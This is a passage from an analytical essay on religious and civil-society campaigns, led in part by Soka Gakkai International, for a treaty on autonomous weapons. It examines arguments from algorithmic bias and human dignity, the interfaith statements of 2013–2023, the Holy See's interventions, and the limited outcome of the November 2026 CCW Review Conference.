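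Evidence from actual wars is harder to interpret. Ashwini K.P. cites reports that the Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems that help generate lists of targets, intensified the destruction in Gaza and contributed to heavy casualties among Palestinian women and children. Human Rights Watch does not count tools that inform targeting decisions as autonomous weapons, though it says they rely on the same technology. The reports are evidence of the harm fast target selection can do to a population, but they do not show that the software made more mistakes about one ethnic group than another.

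Soka Gakkai International made the same inference in its 2025 submission to the UN, without citing a military case. It says that bias can come from history, from how developers process data and build algorithms, and from how people use a system. After a wrong strike, it may be impossible to tell whether the data, the algorithm or the situation was at fault. The organization also expects a failure to regulate military systems to cause harm in policing, border control, housing and health care.

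### Would an unbiased weapon be acceptable?

Ramsay-Jones linked bias to Buddhism in remarks in August 2024. According to Soka Gakkai International, her warning against building happiness on someone else's suffering rests on the Buddhist view that "no one issue, person or thing exists in a vacuum". People whom the software would rarely misjudge therefore also have a reason to object, because their safety would depend on harm to others.

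The Buddhist idea resembles intersectionality in treating different injustices as connected. But the Buddhist idea applies to all life, while intersectionality is about how societies disadvantage particular people. Ramsay-Jones does not derive one from the other, and her chapter does not mention Buddhism.

Dehumanisation, which she calls "the real issue", is a firmer link between dignity and racial bias. Using a biased weapon would mean valuing some lives less than others. Removing the bias would end that discrimination, but the weapon would still reduce everyone it targeted to data, which is why SGI and other campaigners object to digital dehumanisation as well as discrimination.

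Her argument from racial bias would therefore not apply to a weapon that worked equally well on everyone, but her argument from dignity still would. Such a weapon is at least conceivable. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the replacement for the police search software reports that it has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between demographic groups. If bias were the only objection to autonomous weapons, a manufacturer with results like these would have answered it. Human Rights Watch says explicitly that its dignity objection would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

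But better engineering does not guarantee fairer use. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police forces successfully lobbied to use a version of the facial recognition software known to be biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer possible suspects. An army short of targets might make a similar choice. Bode (2024) argues in *Falling under the radar* that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one. A government could also use an unbiased weapon only in minority neighbourhoods. Thompson Chengeta, quoted by Human Rights Watch, expects that when states use these weapons in policing and counterterrorism, the rights most often at stake will be those of people of colour and Muslim civilians.

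The argument about bias is useful to SGI because it can persuade people who judge weapons by the number of deaths. A weapon might reduce civilian deaths overall and still increase them in one ethnic group. Someone unmoved by Ikeda's argument about mercy may still care about that increase.

A ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons would answer both objections, because software would not judge who looks like a fighter or decide that a particular person should die. These are two of the reasons Human Rights Watch supports such a ban. Campaigners would not need to prove how biased a future weapon would be, and manufacturers could not avoid the ban by making a less biased one.

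The ban would still leave gaps. It would not cover software that recommends human targets for an officer to approve, and a weapon that attacked vehicles could mistake the trucks civilians drive in one region for military ones. Policing is a larger gap, because the Geneva talks have focused on armed conflict, although Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to apply to police as well as armies. Most of Ramsay-Jones's evidence comes from policing, so a ban that applied only in war would not cover the setting where her case is strongest.

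### Inequality among the campaigners

Ramsay-Jones expects disarmament organisations to examine themselves too. In her chapter, she argues that a lack of diversity weakens a movement's legitimacy, accountability and solidarity. She asks campaigners to start by looking at "whose voice is not present" and to confront the misuse of power in their own organisations. The coalition's working group on intersectionality, which she helped to found, was one attempt to do this.

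Farah Bogani of Stop Killer Robots drafted the coalition's *Civil Society Statement on Race and Intersectionality in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) with input from Ramsay-Jones and three coalition colleagues. Bogani delivered it to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 8 October 2021. The statement lists 84 supporters at the time of delivery, including SGI, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and 99 by 21 October.

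The statement places biased autonomous weapons in a longer history of harm from weapons. It says that nuclear tests displaced Indigenous and Pacific Islander communities and left their land toxic, and argues that armed drone strikes perpetuate racial and gender biases. It calls the lack of a deliberate anti-racist approach to disarmament "a monumental oversight" and asks who leads the discussions and whose experience is missing.

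The statement is more specific about the harm done by weapons than about the organisations that signed it. It contains no targets for recruitment or leadership and no guidance on how the signatories should share money or speaking time. Ramsay-Jones's chapter also gives no figures on who runs disarmament groups, so her criticism of them is harder to check than her claims about software.

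## What have the interfaith statements demanded, and have they affected the treaty talks?

SGI often makes joint appeals to governments with other religious groups, most of them Christian. Religious campaigners first asked for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, but since 2023 they have asked for a ban on some and rules for the rest. Many states now want much the same, but there is little evidence that religious groups persuaded them. The states that most needed persuading have not changed their minds.

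### From a full ban to a partial one

The oldest statement, Brot für die Welt's *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, is undated. It probably comes from the campaign's early years, because it mentions the campaign's launch in April 2013 and says that the weapons do not exist yet. In it, unnamed "religious leaders, faith groups and faith-based organizations" call on all governments to work towards a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

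The declaration calls robotic warfare an affront to human dignity and the sacredness of life, but most of its reasons are practical ones that an atheist could accept. It argues that the weapons will not distinguish properly between soldiers and civilians, that nobody will answer for the deaths, and that leaders will go to war more easily if their own soldiers are safe. It goes too far in saying that no commander could be legally responsible, because a commander who knowingly launched a weapon that could not tell civilians from soldiers would already be breaking the laws of war. Its best argument was that religious leaders, who had opposed landmines and cluster munitions after those weapons had done terrible harm, could this time act before the harm was done.

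SGI helped write the next text, "A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity", for the first International Day of Human Fraternity on 4 February 2021. Its partners were Pax Christi Northern California, part of a Catholic peace movement, and the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches. Soka Gakkai International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021) lists 38 endorsing organisations as of July 2021.

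The plea took up the subject Ramsay-Jones had been writing about, warning that machine learning tends to repeat existing biases, to the detriment of vulnerable people, and that governments could use the weapons for policing and border control, as Ekklesia (2021) reported. It urged a "firm rejection" of the development of fully autonomous weapons, but it asked UN member states to commit to preserving meaningful human control over the use of force. A government could make that commitment without giving up much, since the standard is so disputed.

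The third statement came from an interfaith group that campaigners formed at a meeting in Costa Rica. Fifteen organisations, including SGI, endorsed it in May 2023, while the expert group was meeting in Geneva. According to the text published by the World Council of Churches, they asked states to regulate "weapons with limited autonomy" and to ban any autonomous weapon that is designed to attack people or that nobody can keep under meaningful human control.

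The first declaration would ban a drone that hunts tanks by itself over a small area for half an hour, while the 2023 statement would probably allow it under rules if people kept meaningful control. Both would ban a drone that hunts soldiers. The 2023 statement is less clear about a weapon that attacks only objects but has a lot of autonomy, because it does not define "limited" autonomy.

The signatories did not explain the change, but two points in their statement help explain it. By 2023 they thought armies were already killing with increasingly autonomous weapons, so it was too late for a purely preventive ban. They also welcomed the states and international organisations already calling for prohibitions on systems that target people. Because the religious groups were joining a position that others already held, it is harder to credit them with the later support for it.

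SGI's own demands narrowed in the same way between 2019 and 2026.

### Who signed

Pax Christi International's *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) describes the fifteen endorsers of the 2023 statement as Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations. This is generous, since SGI is the only Buddhist one and none has a name that identifies it as Muslim, although the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization is from Pakistan. At least four have no obvious religious character, including the Stop Killer Robots campaigns of Hungary and New Zealand. Six endorsers are from New Zealand.

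The 2021 list is broader. About half of its 38 organisations are Christian. Two are Buddhist by name, one is Muslim by name, and the others are interfaith, secular or hard to classify. The list includes groups from Mexico, Nigeria and Australia. No organisation on either list is recognisably Jewish. Only four organisations endorsed both statements: SGI, the World Council of Churches, the Pakistani organisation and a Christian institute in Ibadan, Nigeria.

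The number of signatures is a poor measure of support because the World Council of Churches counts the same as St Andrew's on the Terrace, a single Presbyterian church in Wellington. An organisation's endorsement is also weak evidence of what its members think, or of whether they have heard of the subject.

Ramsay-Jones's question about whose voice is missing also applies to these lists. The Pakistani organisation comes closest to the experience that Williams wants researchers to start from, because people in parts of Pakistan lived under American drones for years.

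### The Geneva dialogue of August 2024

On 27 August 2024 the World Council of Churches hosted an interfaith dialogue at the UN in Geneva, as a side event to a session of the expert group. Stop Killer Robots supported it, and 40 people took part, according to the World Council of Churches. The speakers represented Christianity, Islam, Soka Gakkai and the Bahá'í faith. Ramsay-Jones spoke for SGI, mainly about algorithmic bias.

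Kolade Fadahunsi, a Methodist minister from Nigeria, started from the commandment against killing. He said that murderers and those who willingly help them commit a grave sin, so if a machine kills without human control, "who is responsible to carry this sin?" This is the worry about accountability in religious terms, and a Christian could adapt Leveringhaus's answer by saying that the sin belongs to the people who launched the weapon. That answer is harder to apply to an operator who took every reasonable care and still caused a death.

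Illés Katona, a young Hungarian campaigner in the audience, made a point closer to Ikeda's. He said that people have an instinct for peace even when they are at war and can use it to help bring the war to an end, whereas a war run by machines would lead only to more war. Raza Shah Khan, head of the Pakistani organisation, asked states to build trust and work towards a binding treaty.

The World Council's account quotes campaigners and religious representatives but no diplomats. The event gave religious groups a place on the sidelines of the talks, but its effect on the negotiators is unknown.

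### Will machines ever be conscious?

The 2023 statement says that many scientists who work on artificial intelligence "are largely in agreement" with the religious conviction that machines will never have human consciousness or feel emotions such as compassion. It names no scientists and cites no survey. Pax Christi International's summary leaves out the scientists and presents the claim about machines only as a conviction of faith, which is easier to defend.

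The word "never" is hard to justify, because someone can be confident that the targeting software in today's weapons feels nothing and still not know what people will build in a hundred years. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness is, and under some of their theories, a machine could have it.

The case for a treaty does not depend on the claim. The weapons states are discussing do not feel compassion now, and states could amend a treaty if that changed. The arguments about bias and about wars becoming easier to start would also apply to conscious weapons. Much of the argument about dignity would too, since being conscious does not make anyone merciful, as the history of human soldiers shows.

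Ikeda's argument about conscience is more open to challenge. He objected that autonomous weapons cannot recognise an enemy as someone like themselves and refuse to fire. If a future machine could do so, his followers would have to decide whether they objected to machines themselves or to killers without a conscience. The signatories made their case easier to criticise than it needed to be by tying it to a prediction about all future machines.

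### The Catholic position

The Catholic Church does not belong to the World Council of Churches and takes part in the talks through the Holy See, its central government. The Holy See is a party to the CCW, so it can submit papers and object to decisions, while SGI can only observe. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi (2013) addressed the convention's annual meeting on autonomous weapons before the first informal talks.

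On 22 November 2018 his successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic, asked the members to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons before they became a reality (Glatz, *Vatican official*). He called this a "courageous and enlightened decision" like those states had made about other weapons. By December 2021 the Holy See was disappointed with the expert group's minimal progress and was pressing for a legally binding instrument (Zengarini, 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*).

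Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero repeated his words at the UN in Geneva on 26 August, the day before the interfaith dialogue, according to Aleteia's *Holy See calls on UN to end AI weapons development* (2024). In February 2026 the Holy See again called for an immediate moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons. Its representative argued that the weapons make conflict more likely by removing the burden of responsibility, as Altieri (2026) reported in *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*.

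Pope Leo XIV then addressed the subject in his first encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) quotes the encyclical's central sentence on weapons, which rules out delegating lethal decisions to "opaque or automated processes". The word "opaque" extends the principle beyond autonomous weapons. An officer who approves a target suggested by software, without being able to tell why the software suggested it, has arguably delegated the decision too.

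The Holy See brought the encyclical to the Review Conference in a working paper dated 19 November 2026. It asked for a moratorium during negotiations, followed by a binding instrument. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the instrument would ban systems that choose people as targets or that can cause casualties by accident, and would regulate the rest. The ban on systems that choose people as targets is almost the same as the interfaith demand of 2023. The ban on systems that can cause accidental casualties would need tighter drafting, because almost any weapon can kill someone by accident.

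Two of the paper's arguments are also very close to Ikeda's. The first is that moral judgement involves conscience and "recognizing others as people", and the second is that rebuilding after a war depends partly on how the two sides fought it (Catholic World Report, *Holy See to UN weapons conference*, 2026). Ikeda made the same points with the night march and the banquet in Leningrad. The similarity suggests that the paper and Ikeda share more than a general respect for life, though it is not evidence that either borrowed from the other.

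They also share a difficulty. In the week of the conference, Cardinal Michael Czerny said in Sofia that the pope regards just war theory, the traditional Christian account of when war is permissible, as superseded. If the Church now doubts that wars can be just, its objection to autonomous weapons is part of a much larger objection to war. As InfoVaticana points out, the working paper avoids this question. It does not address armed defence, and argues from humanitarian law that a person must be able to answer for each death.

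The World Council of Churches has widened its demands. Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* reports that in June 2026 the council joined a statement asking states and technology companies to stop the use of artificial intelligence in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Kathpress' *Genf* reported that the statement had 226 signatories from campaign groups, universities and the technology industry. The statement also covers software that only recommends targets, which a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons would not cover.

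### How many states want a treaty?

Support among states has clearly grown, but the published totals measure different things. The 2025 and September 2026 figures below come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), and the 2023 figure comes from Pax Christi International. The last figure listed is in the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

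| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 90 | Legally binding prohibitions and regulations |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the expert group's draft |
| September 2026 | 76 | Negotiations based on that draft, including 70 CCW members |
| September 2026 | 130 | A binding instrument in general, at any time since the count began |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, halfway through the Review Conference |

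The rise from 42 to 76 is the most informative comparison because both figures measure the same commitment. The September figure of 130 includes statements made over several years, some by states outside the CCW, so the November figure of 98 does not show a fall in support. The 163 in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* refers to a General Assembly resolution, which a state can support without promising to negotiate anything.

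Much of the increase came from governments acting in groups. Brazil delivered the joint statement of September 2025 on behalf of 42 countries. In March 2026, 26 more states said they were ready to negotiate on the draft. At the same session, the CCW's African members spoke together in favour of binding law. By September, a majority of the convention's members were willing to negotiate on the draft.

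### The outcome in November 2026

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, but not to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries, a majority, had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The agreement does not settle whether the future rules will be binding.

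The supporters of a treaty gave way in stages. On Friday afternoon the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. By early Saturday, according to Løvold, this had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Even after the final concessions, Russia or the United States can block whatever the new process produces.

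Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, was more hopeful. Its foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Thöni said that the next stage should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The interfaith group asked for the same division in 2023, but its members wanted new prohibitions, while Thöni was talking about what existing law already forbids.

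### Influence or coincidence?

The public accounts of the talks contain no direct evidence that the interfaith statements influenced them, such as a government that cited a statement when it changed its position, a diplomat who remembered being persuaded by one, or a draft that took a phrase from a religious text.

States sent the UN Secretary-General 45 submissions on autonomous weapons in 2024. Of these, 64% favoured a mixture of bans and regulation, which the interfaith group had asked for a year earlier, and 24% favoured a comprehensive ban. But some states and international organisations had already called for such a mixture when the group made its request, and the group praised them for it.

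Of the same submissions, 89% mention ethics, but this is weak evidence of religious campaigners' influence because the General Assembly had asked states for their views from an ethical perspective, among others. Only a third mentioned bias of any kind, whether racial, gender or algorithmic. The request did not list bias, so states that raised it had more of a choice. Ramsay-Jones, SGI and the 2021 plea had all raised the issue by then, but so had secular campaigners and academics, and the total does not separate their effects.

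The Holy See has a stronger claim to have taken part in the diplomacy. Its working paper repeats the encyclical's phrase "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", so language from a religious text reached the conference in an official document. Farge lists the pope with the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross among those who had called for binding rules. Neither AFP nor Løvold mentions any religious body in reporting the outcome.

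The paper came too late to shape the main proposal. It is dated the Thursday of the conference, and by that evening delegations were disputing every operative part of the proposal. Pope Leo had called for a ban before the Geneva talks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* on 31 October. The United States, Leo's home country, still opposed a treaty.

Religious groups may have had more effect away from Geneva. In November 2019 the World Council of Churches asked its member churches to lobby their governments for a ban, and it later published a campaign guide for them. If a church in Nigeria or New Zealand persuaded a minister, the evidence would be in that country's correspondence and parliamentary debates. African states' support for a treaty makes this worth investigating, but governments have many reasons to want a treaty against weapons that richer countries are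 likely to have first.

SGI's most obvious route to a government is Komeito, the Japanese party that Soka Gakkai founded, which was a junior partner in most of Japan's governments between 1999 and 2025. Japan is active in the talks and spoke at least five times at the expert group's session in March 2026. But Komeito's origins alone do not show that SGI affected Japan's position. That would require evidence that Komeito pressed for a change on autonomous weapons and that the government made the change for that reason.
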